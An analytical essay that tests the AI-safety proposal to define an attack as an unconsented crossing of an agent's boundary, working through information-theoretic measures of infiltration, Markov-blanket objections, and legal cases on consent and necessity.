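# Counterexamples to defining attack as an unconsented crossing of an agent's boundary

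## The definition and what it was meant to achieve

In AI safety research, a boundary is whatever separates the inside of a living thing or decision-maker from its surroundings. Examples include a cell's membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard and a state's border. Since 2022 several researchers, chiefly Andrew Critch, David Dalrymple (who writes as davidad) and Chris Lakin, have explored whether boundaries could be used to define harm or attack without first settling what is good or fair. The idea has a precursor in political philosophy. In 1974 Robert Nozick described a person's rights as a line that others may not cross without permission.

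Under the crossing definition, the strictest form of the idea, an act is an attack on an agent if and only if it crosses the agent's boundary without the agent's consent. Critch, Dalrymple and Lakin all defend looser versions. The strict form is still the one to examine, because no single case can refute a claim hedged with "mostly", and we learn little when a case goes against it.

An agent here is anything that perceives, decides and acts, including bacteria and governments as well as people. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, prefers the term "living system", since many living things are not very agent-like. He divides a system's boundary into a passive part, through which the surroundings act on the inside (perception), and an active part, through which the inside acts on the surroundings (action). A crossing is an influence that reaches the inside by some route other than perception.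 A threatening letter is not a crossing, because it affects its reader through his eyes and his own thinking, but a sedative in his tea is, because it changes his brain whatever he sees or thinks. Critch measures the influence of crossings in bits and calls the quantity infiltration.

Critch's *Acausal normalcy* (2023) lists the membrane, the skin, the fence and the border among its examples of boundaries, and describes respecting a boundary as approaching it in ways "gated on the consent of the person or entity on the other side". Consent distinguishes a piercer who puts a needle through a customer's ear from a stranger who does it on the bus, and a neighbour who is invited in through the gate from one who climbs over at night. It also distinguishes foreign troops a state has invited from those invading it, though somebody has to speak for the state, and people sometimes fight civil wars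 over who that is.

Critch illustrates how a cell could consent with a story about two paramecia, single-celled organisms he names Alex and Bailey, that exchange DNA. In his scheme, every living system follows a decision rule that determines what it does next from its inner state and perceptions. If Alex opens up without interfering with Bailey's decision rule, and Bailey opens by following that rule, a crossing has occurred but no violation. Consent at this level means only that the crossing followed the other party's rule. That standard may be too weak, because a cell would then consent to infection whenever its own rule let a virus in. In the discussion under Lakin's *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* (2024), a commenter pointed out that viruses generally do not break through a cell's membrane. The cell lets them in, much as it lets in nutrients, and the commenter could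 not distinguish the two cases without mentioning preferences.

### Why leave values out?

One way to give a very capable machine a rule against attacking people is to have it act on human values, but then somebody must write those values down, and people have long disagreed about them. In a January 2023 comment, which Lakin collected in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), Dalrymple instead gave his favourite target as "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings". He called it "nowhere near as ambitious or idiosyncratic" as human values, and thought it less unnatural than corrigibility, the property of a machine that cooperates when its makers want to correct it.

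The rule is part of Dalrymple's larger plan, the Open Agency Architecture, in which an AI system works out its actions inside a detailed model of the world and people check the resulting futures against a specification. His deontic sufficiency hypothesis ("deontic" means to do with duties and prohibitions) is that there is some set of human-understandable features of those futures such that humanity very probably survives if every feature stays near zero, and that keeping them all at zero is technically feasible. He was optimistic about this largely because of work by Critch and the mathematician Scott Garrabrant on formalizing boundaries, which suggested boundary violations as the features to hold at zero.

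Lakin quotes an explanation of the plan that shows how modest its aim is. A boundary rule would help keep people from dying of violence or pandemics, but probably not of cancer, because a tumour grows inside the patient's boundary and curing it would mean crossing that boundary. A rule against attacks can leave out cancer, though a rule meant to embody human values hardly could. This narrower scope is much of its appeal, because people who agree on little else might accept it.

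Critch also favours boundaries because outsiders can, in principle, check them and get the same answer. In a December 2022 passage that Lakin quotes, he set out to treat boundaries as more basic than preferences, not as one more thing that agents happen to prefer. Preferences are internal to an agent, so others must infer them from behaviour, whereas observers can identify a boundary by looking at which events depend on which. Critch expects very different beings to agree more easily on norms built from such widely available concepts than on norms built from anyone's particular tastes. He labels this speculation, though he suspects that a theorem could support it. A reviewer of *Acausal normalcy* found the claim that boundaries play a key role in such norms only somewhat plausible, and complained that Critch had so far offered little compelling mathematics for it.

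Even if Critch is right about observability, observers who agree on where every boundary lies still have to decide which ones to protect. Antibiotics, for example, cross the boundaries of billions of bacteria, and nobody objects. Dalrymple makes this decision by specifying "sentient beings", a choice that could not come from counting bits. The crossing definition can accommodate the example by counting antibiotics as an attack on bacteria and leaving open whether that matters. But a safety rule built on the definition then needs at least one further choice, about whose boundaries to protect.

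Lakin states the proposal most directly when he suggests that the safety of agents may largely be the preservation of their membranes (his word for boundaries). On this view, respecting a bacterium means leaving its membrane intact, which doesn't require finding out what the bacterium would like. He describes the result as bare minimum safety, meaning that an agent with an intact membrane stays safe and keeps control of its own inside but has no guarantee that the world outside will go well for it. He also writes that the absence of piercing captures only "a good chunk" of safety, and he asks readers for violations of safety that involve no piercing. Two months later, in *How I turned doing therapy into object-level AI safety research* (2024), he repeated this qualification and the hope behind the work, which was that if one could specify badness formally, one could write its absence into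 the specification of a provably safe AI.

### Nozick's line around the person

Nozick wrote *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) to defend a minimal state, one that protects people's lives, liberty, property and contracts and does nothing more. In the chapter on prohibition and compensation he imagines a line that "circumscribes an area in moral space around an individual", and asks what others may do about it. His rule for permission is short: "Voluntary consent opens the border for crossings." A boxing match is the example in *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Each of us has a right not to be struck on the nose, and two boxers waive it by agreeing to fight. (Nozick goes on to allow some crossings without consent, provided that the crosser pays compensation.)

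Nozick's rule is nearly the same as Critch's, but his line is different. For John Locke, the seventeenth-century philosopher whose theory of natural rights Nozick takes up, a person's natural rights fix where the line runs. Nozick notes that others would fix it by other considerations, but on any of these views it is a moral line. To find out whether a loud party or a ruinous price cut crosses it, one has to know already what the neighbours or the competitors have a right to. Nozick was open about this and called his starting point "by intention far from nonmoral". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, aggression itself seems to need explaining in terms of rights specified beforehand, which would make the definition of aggression a moralized one.

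The boundaries researchers in effect keep Nozick's rule but replace his line with one that an observer could find without any opinion about rights. If this works, one can define attack first and argue about rights afterwards. The four standard examples do not suit this purpose equally well. A membrane or a skin exists whatever anyone believes. A fence does too, but a farmer who moves it ten metres in the night does not acquire ten metres of his neighbour's land, because the boundary that matters is the property line the fence marks, which exists by law and custom. Most national borders also exist by law and custom, so half of the examples already depend on rules about who owns what.

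### False alarms, misses and imported values

A counterexample tests the crossing definition against a case people are confident about. The definition can fail by counting something as an attack when it is not, which is a false alarm, or by missing a real attack. A man looking at his phone steps off the kerb in front of a bus, and a stranger grabs his arm and pulls him back. The grip moves his body by force, regardless of what he had perceived or decided, and he had not consented to it. The crossing definition therefore counts the rescue as an attack, though hardly anyone would call it one.

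A commenter on Lakin's 2024 post described the opposite failure, an attack that the definition misses, in which someone destroys all your food sources but never touches your body. Dalrymple answered that this almost surely does not pierce the boundary, and that a safety agenda would therefore also need a handful of positive goals, such as providing clean water and food. Those goals might keep people alive, but the definition would still not count deliberate starvation as an attack. Another reply suggested extending the boundary to cover property. But the food may belong to a farmer, as somebody pointed out, and then the extended definition would count destroying it as an attack on the farmer but not on the person who starves.

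A crossing is a false alarm for the definition only if it is not an attack, so a justified crossing is not necessarily a false alarm. Roman Leventov, commenting on Lakin's compilation, argued that counterexamples are easy to find, and one of his was killing Hitler in 1940, which most people would think ethical. This is a good objection to a rule against ever crossing a boundary, but not to the definition, because killing Hitler would plainly have been an attack on him. Deciding whether a case is an attack does take ordinary judgment, but judgment used to test a definition need not become part of it, just as people can check a thermometer against their own sense of hot and cold without building that sense into it.

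One commenter under Lakin's post predicted that every version of the idea would fail. If the membrane is drawn tightly, it will be easy to list ways of torturing or destroying the agent without piercing it. If it is wide enough to rule those out, people will cross each other's membranes all day long, and only implicit consent will distinguish attacks from ordinary contact. Another participant objected that the commenter had made a prediction about all possible membranes without an argument that covered them all. That objection is fair, but the prediction is still a good guess about the kind of trouble to expect, and we can test it by going through cases and seeing what it takes to fix them.

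A repair adds a clause to the definition or changes an existing one. Some repairs bring back value judgments that the definition was meant to avoid. To identify them, suppose two people agree on every fact of a case, including the local customs and what everyone involved wants, said and signed. If they could still disagree about how a clause applies because they differ on what is good, fair or owed, the clause imports a value judgment.

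The facts in this test include facts about values. In a village where people walk across each other's fields after the harvest, a visitor who thinks the practice outrageous can still record it accurately. Suppose one owner puts up a sign forbidding it, and the walkers keep coming. Two observers may know all about the custom and the sign and still disagree about whether the walkers have consent, because one thinks owners should have the last word and the other thinks a village's old understandings bind its members. A clause that referred to "the consent that counts" would therefore require a value judgment. Referring to posted signs instead would avoid this, since anyone can read a sign, but it might give the wrong answer in other cases.

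Disagreement caused by missing information does not count under the test. If two doctors disagree about whether a drug reaches the brain, they need an experiment. It also doesn't matter if people want the definition for moral reasons. Doctors want to reduce fever, but "a temperature above 38 degrees" is still a factual definition of it.

Nozick's rule of consent shows how a definition of attack can easily come to depend on a moral judgment. Locke held that you cannot make it right for another person to kill you by giving permission, because you have no right to kill yourself and so cannot transfer one. Nozick held that a person may permit anything at all, unless he has an obligation to someone else not to. The two could agree on every detail of a mercy killing and still disagree about whether the dying man's consent made the boundary crossing permissible. Nozick asked readers who agreed with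 Locke to set the question aside as divisive and irrelevant to his immediate purposes, but anyone defining attack has to address it. If "consent" means that the man said yes, the killing was not an attack, and a follower of Locke may well think the definition has wrongly excluded it. If it means consent that he was entitled to give, applying the definition requires a judgment about what he was entitled to permit.

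## How a crossing is measured

Critch's measure of crossing rests on the Markov blanket, an idea that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in the 1980s. A Markov blanket is a set of variables which, once known, makes the inside and the outside of a system statistically independent. Suppose a family spends the winter snowed in, with a telephone as its only link to the town. The family's mood may follow the price of bread, because callers complain about prices. But somebody who had listened to every call would learn nothing further about the mood by looking up the price. The calls are a Markov blanket around the household. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, write the condition as

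p(s, z | b) = p(s | b) × p(z | b)

where z stands for the inside, s for the outside and b for the blanket. For anyone who knows b, the chance of finding a particular inside together with a particular outside is the product of their separate chances, which is what independence means.

Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a* adds a direction to this picture. It divides the world at any given moment into four non-overlapping parts: the environment (E), the inside (V, for viscera), and the passive (P) and active (A) parts of the boundary. The environment mainly controls the features in P, and the inside mainly controls those in A. If the boundary is perfect, influence enters only through P and leaves only through A.

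Sorting a real body into these parts requires some judgment. A hand that feels its way along a wall in the dark acts and perceives at once. Garrabrant, commenting on the post, doubted that the split between A and P was natural, since both sides, or neither, seem to control some parts of a boundary. Critch suggested assigning each feature of the boundary according to how much each side controls it, using the Shapley value, a standard method of dividing credit among joint causes. This always gives an answer, but a feature that the inside controls by a narrow margin then counts wholly as action.

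### Infiltration in bits

No real boundary is perfect, so Critch measures how far influence gets round it. His formula for infiltration is

Infiltration = Agg over t of I( (Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁) ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ )

At time step t, Eₜ is the environment, Vₜ is the inside, Aₜ is the actions and Pₜ is the perceptions. Vₜ₊₁ and Aₜ₊₁ are the inside and the actions one step later. I( X ; Y | Z ) is conditional mutual information, the amount by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X for somebody who already knows Z. It is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Agg is a rule for combining the values for all the steps into one number. Critch doesn't choose a rule but mentions the average, an average that discounts later steps, and the maximum.

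Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, give the full definition of conditional mutual information:

I( X ; Y | Z ) = Σ p(x, y, z) log [ p(x, y | z) / ( p(x | z) p(y | z) ) ]

The sum runs over all combinations of values. The fraction compares how often x and y occur together, given z, with how often they would by chance. If they are independent given z, the fraction is always 1, so its logarithm and the whole sum are 0. Zero infiltration is therefore the Markov blanket condition applied inward from one step to the next.

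The formula for infiltration does not include the next perceptions, Pₜ₊₁, so the environment can change what a person sees and hears without adding to the score. Only influence that reaches her interior or her actions without going through her present perceptions counts. Critch also defines a counterpart, exfiltration, for influence that leaks outward. It is relevant to privacy and mind-reading, but the crossing definition does not use it.

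### A one-step example

A woman is about to swallow a mouthful of tea. Her inside, actions and perceptions at this moment are fixed and known, and E is a fair coin. If it lands heads, the tea contains a poison she cannot taste and she is poisoned at the next step; if it lands tails, she stays well. Somebody who knows everything about her but has not seen the coin has one bit of uncertainty about her next state. Seeing the coin removes all of it, so infiltration is 1 bit. The calculation is the same if a surgeon cuts an anaesthetized patient on heads and leaves her alone on tails.

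Now suppose the coin decides whether somebody speaks to her. The sound reaches her ears at the next step and her brain only after that, so the result of the flip gives no information about the next state of her inside. One step later the sound is part of P, which the formula takes as known, so the flip adds no information then either. The speech scores 0 at both steps, however much it upsets her.

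In the last case, heads releases a pollutant that makes her itch with probability 0.01, and on tails she never itches. Before anyone sees the coin, the chance of an itch is 0.005, so the uncertainty about whether she will itch is about 0.0454 bits. Seeing the coin reduces this to 0.0404 bits on average. The difference, about 0.005 bits, is the infiltration.

| What the coin decides | Chance of a changed inside on heads | Chance on tails | Infiltration |
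|---|---|---|---|
| Unnoticed poison | 1 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Scalpel under anaesthetic | 1 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Speech, acting through hearing | 0 at this step | 0 | 0 bits |
| Pollutant that may cause an itch | 0.01 | 0 | about 0.005 bits |

The number of bits measures how strongly the inside depends on the environment, whether or not the effect is harmful. A vitamin that reliably changed her blood would score 1 bit, the same as the poison.

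The poison's score also depends on what P contains. Tea touches the mouth and the gut lining before it reaches any other organ. If P included the complete physical state of those surfaces, and the time steps were short enough, the poison would pass through P and score 0, as speech does. To get the result in the table, a modeller has to put the gut lining into V and reserve P for sensing, such as taste. The skin under the scalpel has to go into V for the same reason.

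The choice of Agg can reverse a ranking. Suppose each step lasts one minute, and a woman faces the poison coin once in a year while her neighbour faces the pollutant coin every minute. By the maximum, the poison scores 200 times as much as the pollutant. By the average, it scores less than a two-thousandth as much, because its single bit is spread over 525,600 minutes. A rule against attacks could hardly use the plain average, because killing someone can take so little time that the average would be tiny.

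### Sure poisons and withheld cures

Critch doesn't draw the next two consequences, but they follow directly from his formula. First, if the poisoner poisons the tea every time instead of tossing a coin, E is constant and carries no information, so infiltration is 0, even though the most reliable poisoner is the most important one for a safety rule to catch. Second, a poison that is present with probability p scores as many bits as a coin with that bias, which is 1 bit at one half, 0.47 at one in ten and 0.011 at one in a thousand. At about one in 2,500, a lethal poison scores no more than the itch in the table.

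The other consequence is that infiltration doesn't identify which act is the intrusion. Suppose an unconscious patient has a fatal infection, and a doctor tosses a coin to decide whether to inject the cure. On heads the patient recovers, and on tails she gets worse. Infiltration is 1 bit, and swapping the labels on the coin leaves the sum unchanged. Scoring each outcome separately doesn't help, because heads and tails each contribute exactly 1 bit. Most people would say that only the injection crosses her boundary, and the crossing definition needs that distinction before consent can be considered.

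The measure has a similar problem with attacks that the victim sees coming. If a man sees a fist just before it lands, his perceptions already reveal that it is coming. The environment adds no information to them, so the blow scores 0, even though the fist, not the sight of it, caused the bruise. Janzing and colleagues point out that, in general, conditional mutual information is 0 when one cause is a copy of something the observer already knows, however strong that cause's influence. They argue that a measure of causal strength should depend only on an effect's direct causes and how the effect depends on them. If a fair coin had decided whether the attacker threw the punch, their requirements would give the punch's effect on the bruise a strength of 1 bit.

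### Which histories count

The sure poison scores 0 because infiltration depends on a probability distribution over whole histories of the world. Dalcy, a writer on the forum LessWrong, raised this dependence as an objection after considering how to apply the measure to Lenia, a computer simulation in which lifelike patterns glide across a grid. If the distribution covers only worlds containing a single glider and nothing else, so little happens that many arbitrary ways of dividing the grid would show low infiltration. Adding histories in which bullets fly at the glider rules out these boundaries, but then somebody has to decide which events to include and how likely to make them. Dalcy allowed that observers of the physical world might converge on one true distribution, but if a poisoner never fails in that distribution, he would still score 0.

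*Conditional Dependence via Shannon Capacity* (Gao, Kannan and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the same problem with an imagined city that has very few smokers and where smoking inevitably causes lung cancer. Smoking has little factual influence on cancer there because it is so rare, but its potential influence is very high. One way to measure potential influence is to treat every possible value of the cause as equally likely, as the fair coin does in the table. The result then depends on how the possibilities are listed. If the list has three equally deadly poisons and a harmless cup of tea, instead of one poison and the tea, the probability of poison rises from one half to three quarters and the score drops from 1 bit to 0.81.

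Gao and colleagues prefer channel capacity, the highest mutual information that any distribution over the causes could produce. Relisting the poisons doesn't change it, and the sure poisoner scores 1 bit again. But a cup of tea that nobody ever poisons also scores 1 bit, because it could have carried poison. By this measure, a hammer on a shelf infiltrates everyone it could injure. Capacity measures how vulnerable an agent is. To identify an attack, we also need to compare what somebody did with what would have happened otherwise.

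### Dalrymple's prediction-error test

Dalrymple proposed an alternative test in January 2024, in the comments under Lakin's *Agent membranes and formalizing safety*, where a reader had asked what counts as piercing a membrane. The test uses a detailed physical model of the world and two simpler models, one closed and one open. The closed model represents the agent with its boundary intact, so outside influences reach the inside only in the usual ways. The open model has the same variables but allows influences to cross the boundary anywhere. An act pierces the boundary if it makes the closed model's predictions worse, relative to those of the best open model, than they would have been without the act.

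The open model keeps surprises that have nothing to do with the outside from counting as crossings. If an artery bursts from a weakness that neither model represents, the event is equally surprising under both, so there is no crossing.

This is closer to Critch's approach than it looks. He too considers how badly a decision rule that uses only V, A and P describes what a living system does next, and he notes that a perfect description requires zero infiltration. One error measure he suggests is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how far the predicted probabilities are from the actual ones. With that measure, the smallest average error that any decision rule can achieve at a given step equals the infiltration at that step. But the rule that achieves this is fitted to the actual histories, including the poisoner's habits, so a woman whose tea always contains poison is easy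 to predict. Dalrymple's verdicts on particular cases suggest a closed model fitted to typical conditions, which does not adapt to the poisoner.

He does not say how to measure prediction error, so this example uses surprise in bits. When an event happens that a model gave probability q, the model's error is log(1/q) bits. Suppose the closed model gives a healthy woman one chance in a thousand of collapsing in the next minute. If somebody poisons her and she collapses, the closed model's error is about 10 bits, while the open model, which accounts for the poison, has no error. Without the poison, the two models would have had equal error. The act therefore raises the relative error by about 10 bits, even if the poisoner tossed a coin to decide whether to do it.

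| Case | Infiltration | Prediction-error test |
|---|---|---|
| Poison, by coin toss | 1 bit | giving it is a crossing |
| Poison, with certainty | 0 bits | giving it is a crossing |
| Scalpel, by coin toss | 1 bit | cutting is a crossing |
| Speech, acting through hearing | 0 bits | no crossing |
| Pollutant, by coin toss | about 0.005 bits | releasing it is a very small crossing |
| Cure, by coin toss | 1 bit | injecting it is a crossing, withholding it is not |
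| Blow seen coming | 0 bits | a crossing, if the closed model is causal |

The test now detects the injection, because the closed model predicted that the infection would run its course, and only the injection made that prediction false. (Dalrymple gives the same verdict on withheld cures.) The test detects the blow only if the closed model represents what the sight of a fist causes in a person, which is fear. A model that merely recorded which sights precede which injuries would correctly predict a bruise after the sight of an approaching fist.

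### What counts as typical

Measuring a crossing depends on how the closed model describes the agent's normal functioning. In his answers, Dalrymple refers to the usual flow of information through the senses, typical human abilities and "operating conditions". He sees no fundamental difference between sound and contact. Ordinary speech stays within the conditions that hearing can handle, but a noise loud enough to cause damage exceeds them. He concedes that advertising is a weak point. He thinks that pouring more concrete around somebody who is already walled in adds no crossing.

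The definition therefore has to specify a population, a period and a level of detail for "typical", and what counts as a crossing depends on these choices. Take a town whose water pipes have leached lead for generations. A closed model fitted to the townspeople already reflects their poor concentration, so it is no worse at predicting them after another year of lead. Under a model fitted to people who grew up with clean water, every glass counts as a crossing. Similarly, if the model describes only healthy people, it fails to predict the infection, and a cure that restores the patient to health reduces its error. The injection in the table would then not count as a crossing.

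The size of the score also depends on how frail the victim is. If a man already had an even chance of collapsing, his collapse after being poisoned scores only 1 bit under the closed model instead of 10. This doesn't matter if any increase counts as a crossing, but it would matter for ranking attacks by score or ignoring small scores.

Dalrymple's wording allows two readings of "typical", and only the second requires a value judgment. On the first, "typical" means typical of a population and date named in advance. Two observers with the same data would then get the same answer, whatever they thought about lead. But the model's predictions would include any harm common in that population, so lead that was common there would not count as a crossing. On the second reading, "typical" means working as a human body ought to work, and the lead does count as a crossing. But two people who agreed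 on every fact about the town could still disagree about how well a person ought to be able to concentrate.

### Can a blanket follow a moving agent?

Infiltration and the prediction-error test both assume that one can say which variables make up the agent. Demski (2023), in *Agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets*, presents an argument against this that he credits to Sam Eisenstat. In a causal diagram with one node for each small region of space at each moment, a Markov blanket is a fixed set of nodes. This works for a stone that stays where it is, but a hare may bolt left or right depending on what it hears. A blanket wide enough to cover both possibilities also includes empty air, and a narrower one may miss the hare. Learning which way the hare ran does not help, because the blanket is part of the model before anyone adds the facts. One could draw a diagram with a node that follows the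 hare wherever it goes, but that requires already having decided what counts as the hare.

The researcher John Wentworth replied that the argument applies only to blankets made of nodes in a causal diagram. Independence is more general, so quantities such as the temperature of the hare's skin, wherever the skin is, can also form a blanket. Demski accepted that he had made an unnecessary assumption. For a time he marked the post as no longer endorsed, and its title now says that agent boundaries are not Markov blankets unless the blankets are non-causal. He also pointed out that a blanket with no tie to a causal diagram may not provide causal direction, which Critch needs to distinguish input from output. The crossing definition also needs causal direction, to distinguish perception from other inward crossings.

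Tracking a boundary's movement seems to be a solvable problem. Beck and Ramstead built an algorithm that labels each small element of a system as inside, boundary or environment and lets the labels change over time. It correctly labelled the parts of a burning fuse and of a simulated cell. A greater difficulty is that every variable in a causal diagram has a blanket, made up of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. To pick out the blankets that belong to recognizable objects, Beck and Ramstead add a preference for the simplest overall description. Simplicity is not a moral standard, so this preference adds no value judgment, but it doesn't guarantee that the objects it finds will be people.

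Zarncke (2025), in *Unsupervised agent discovery*, tested a way to find agents' boundaries in a simulation. The program grouped unlabelled data into clusters and accepted as an agent any cluster whose boundary leaked no more than a small amount of information. Agents that shared resources or otherwise interacted soon merged into one, and the program tended to misclassify variables that rarely changed. Both faults would matter in a detector of attacks. Attacker and victim interact, and if the program merges them, it can't detect a crossing of the boundary between them. Most attacks are also rare events for the victim.

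*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, by Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, makes a more general criticism. It is aimed at the neuroscientist Karl Friston, whose theory divides up living systems much as Critch does. Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish Pearl blankets, which are features of a scientist's model, from Friston blankets, which are meant to be the actual edges of things in the world. They argue that the mathematics provides only Pearl blankets, and that getting Friston blankets requires added premises about what the world is like. If they are right, independent observers will find the same boundaries, as Critch hopes, only if those observers first agree on a model. For a woman drinking tea, they would agree on nearly everything and could settle how to treat the gut lining by convention. But two states that claim the same province would each put it in their own V, and each would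 count the other's troops there as a crossing.

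## Surgery and the meaning of consent

In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (February 2024), a written exchange with Lakin, Dalrymple described a patient who agrees to let a surgeon cut into her to remove a tumour. A machine that simply defended people's boundaries, which he called an "overzealous boundary-protector", would stop the blade at her skin, and neither she nor the surgeon could override it. He hoped the remedy would be Critch's boundary protocol, a procedure by which agents could safely open their boundaries to one another. He expected it to be strictly better than his own version of boundaries if it worked, but he didn't see how to work out the mathematics.

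The crossing definition handles surgery in ordinary language by excluding any crossing to which the agent consents, which works for this patient. But the exclusion keeps the definition free of value judgments only if an observer can establish consent from facts alone, as Critch hopes to do with boundaries.

### Following the agent's own rule

In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch does not count a crossing as a violation if it follows the agent's own decision rule, as when two paramecia open up to each other. An observer who had worked out the rule could check for consent in this sense without knowing what the agent wants.

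Surgery fits the account less neatly. The patient's rule takes no direct account of the environment, so it can't be used to predict what the scalpel will do inside her, whether or not she agreed to the cut. She followed her rule earlier, when she signed a form and lay down on the table. Her consent has to extend from those actions to a crossing that happens while she is unconscious, and somebody has to work out how far it extends. She would have signed and lain down in the same way whether the surgeon went on to remove only the tumour or a healthy kidney as well. Whether she consented to losing the kidney depends on what the form said. That is still a fact, but establishing it takes knowledge of language and hospitals as well as of which events depend on which.

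A virus that a cell lets in is an awkward case for the definition because a cell, unlike a surgical patient, gives no explicit consent. The commenter who raised the puzzle under *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* remarked that cells let viruses in "against their better judgement", but a cell has no judgement beyond the rule it follows.

Critch's definition could help provide an answer. He counts a living system as surviving only while its decisions keep its rule valid as a description of it. A nutrient leaves the cell running as before, whereas a virus that takes over the cell's machinery soon makes the old rule a poor description of what the cell does. An observer can also check whether the rule still holds. *boundary violations vs boundary dissolution* (2024) draws a similar distinction between injecting harmless saline into somebody's arm, which only violates a boundary,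 and injecting a deadly poison, which dissolves it.

The saline example also shows why survival cannot substitute for consent. A man who wakes to find a stranger injecting him with salt water will go on functioning, but he has not agreed to anything. A dying patient who asks a doctor to end his life has agreed, even though his decision rule ends with him. A reader of the exchange between Lakin and Dalrymple asked whether euthanasia would then always be a boundary violation. The survival test separates the virus from the nutrient by the damage each does to the cell, so it measures harm rather than consent.

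### The deceived and the drugged

Suppose a surgeon who wants a fee tells a healthy woman that she has a tumour, and after thinking it over she signs the consent form. Nothing interfered with the rule that turned what she heard into a signature, so by Critch's test she consented to the operation. Nearly everybody would say that the surgeon attacked her, but the definition does not count the operation as an attack.

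The definition does better if a surgeon slips a sedative into a patient's coffee and she signs the consent form in a haze. The drug changed her inside by a route other than perception, and she had not agreed to that. A clause could therefore say that consent fails if an earlier unconsented crossing produced it. Applying the clause requires a causal judgment about whether she signed because of the drug, but not a moral judgment. The clause doesn't help with a patient who signs after drinking too much of her own wine, because nobody crossed her boundary. People may disagree about whether her signature should count.

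The lie needs a different repair, because it reached the patient through her hearing. One possible repair is to add a clause saying that consent fails if she would have refused had she known the truth. Whether she would have refused is a factual question, though often a hard one. But suppose the tumour is real and the surgeon is competent, and he has hidden only that he belongs to a church she detests. She would have refused him had she known, so under this clause a successful operation is an attack.

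Courts narrow the clause by asking how closely the hidden fact relates to the act. According to Casemine's *R v BVA [2025] EWCA Crim 1359*, the Court of Appeal decided in October 2025 that secretly filming sexual touching can undo consent to the touching itself, if the filming is closely enough connected to the touching's nature, purpose or performance. Two people who knew everything about a case could still disagree about whether a surgeon's church is closely enough connected to his surgery, because one thinks he owes a patient any fact she cares about and the other thinks he owes her only the medical ones. They could also disagree about how much he must volunteer. Foster's *Tongue Splitting, Nipple Excision, And Ear Removal* quotes a speech in which the judge Lord Templeman required doctors to give enough information for a "balanced judgment", and people can differ about what balance requires.

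We also can't judge whether consent is valid by how much pressure the patient is under. She may sign because the tumour will otherwise kill her, because her daughter begged her to, or because her employer threatened to dismiss her. The tumour probably exerts the strongest pressure, yet nobody thinks it invalidates her consent. We could instead disregard consent only if it was obtained by threatening to take away something the patient has a right to keep. But then we would have to know what she has a right to, so the definition would again depend on Nozick's moral line.

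### Patients who cannot answer

An unconscious man neither agrees nor refuses, so under a plain consent clause any operation on him is an attack. The House of Lords dealt with this problem in *F v West Berkshire Health Authority and another* (1989). F was a woman of 36 with the general mental capacity of a child of four or five. She had formed a sexual relationship with another patient at her hospital and could not have coped with a pregnancy. Her mother asked the courts to declare that sterilizing her would be lawful. F could not understand the operation well enough to consent, and no court had the power to consent for her.

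The judges allowed the operation. Lord Goff relied on necessity, which he traced through older cases about spreading fires and ships' captains who could not reach the ships' owners. He held that one person may act on another's body without consent if there is a need to act, communicating with the other person is not practicable, and a reasonable person would do the same in that person's best interests. He gave the example of a surgeon who amputates the limb of an unconscious railway passenger to free him from the wreckage. He also held that a man who drags another out of the path of an oncoming vehicle commits no wrong. On his reasoning, the bus rescue is not a wrong either, though the crossing definition counts it as an attack.

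Lord Goff also set limits. While a patient is temporarily unconscious, the surgeon should do only what the patient reasonably needs before he wakes and can be asked about the rest. Nobody may act against a person's known wishes, so far as that person is capable of forming them rationally.

"Best interests" is a standard, but for the railway passenger it can be replaced with a factual prediction of what he would have said. This stays close to Critch's account because it applies the man's own decision rule to a question nobody could ask him. Almost any passenger would rather lose a leg than his life, but the prediction changes if this one carries a card refusing amputation. The substitute must apply only when asking is impracticable. Otherwise a nurse could justify drawing blood from a sleeping colleague by pointing out that he always gives it when asked.

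Predicting what F would say doesn't help, because she had never been able to form a view about having children, and someone with an ordinary adult's mind would be a different person. The judges had to decide what was good for her. None of them disputed the facts, but they disagreed about the test, and no further fact about F would have shown which of them was right. Lord Goff and Lord Brandon thought it enough for the doctor to follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. All three judges in the court below had wanted a stricter test, and one of them would have asked whether most experts thought it unreasonable not to offer the operation. Lord Griffiths would have made it unlawful to sterilize a woman in F's position unless the High Court approved it first, and the Supreme Court of Canada had already ruled out such sterilizations except for therapeutic reasons.

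Who can consent is itself in dispute. In 2026 the UK Supreme Court overruled its own 2014 decision and held that someone without the mental capacity to decide about residence and care may still validly consent to confinement, as 39 Essex Chambers' *2026 UKSC 16 Summary* (2026) explains. Mishcon de Reya's *Beyond Capacity* (2026) describes valid consent after the ruling as no longer simply a clear-cut question of capacity. Three charities that had intervened called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty*. The ruling concerns confinement, but whether someone who lacks capacity can consent is also a question for surgery. A resident of a locked care home might be unable to weigh up the alternatives and yet seem content to stay. Two visitors could agree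 on every detail of her state of mind and still disagree about whether her contentment should count as consent.

### Contact nobody asks about

People also bump into one another all day without asking. In Collins v Wilcock (1984), Robert Goff (later Lord Goff) started from the principle that any touching of another person, however slight, may be a battery. He then had to explain why jostling in a crowded supermarket isn't a crime. The traditional explanation was that people who go out impliedly consent to some jostling, and people who go to a party consent to having their hands shaken. Goff moved away from this towards a general exception for contact that is "generally acceptable in the ordinary conduct of daily life", in a passage reproduced in the High Court's *Kevin Marland v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2023). In F's case, five years after Collins, he called implied consent artificial.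 Small children and people with severe mental disorders get jostled like everyone else, and they can't have consented to it.

A commenter on Lakin's post predicted that a wide enough membrane would reduce the whole framework to implied consent. English judges have used implied consent to justify everyday contact, but the leading judge among them preferred not to rely on it.

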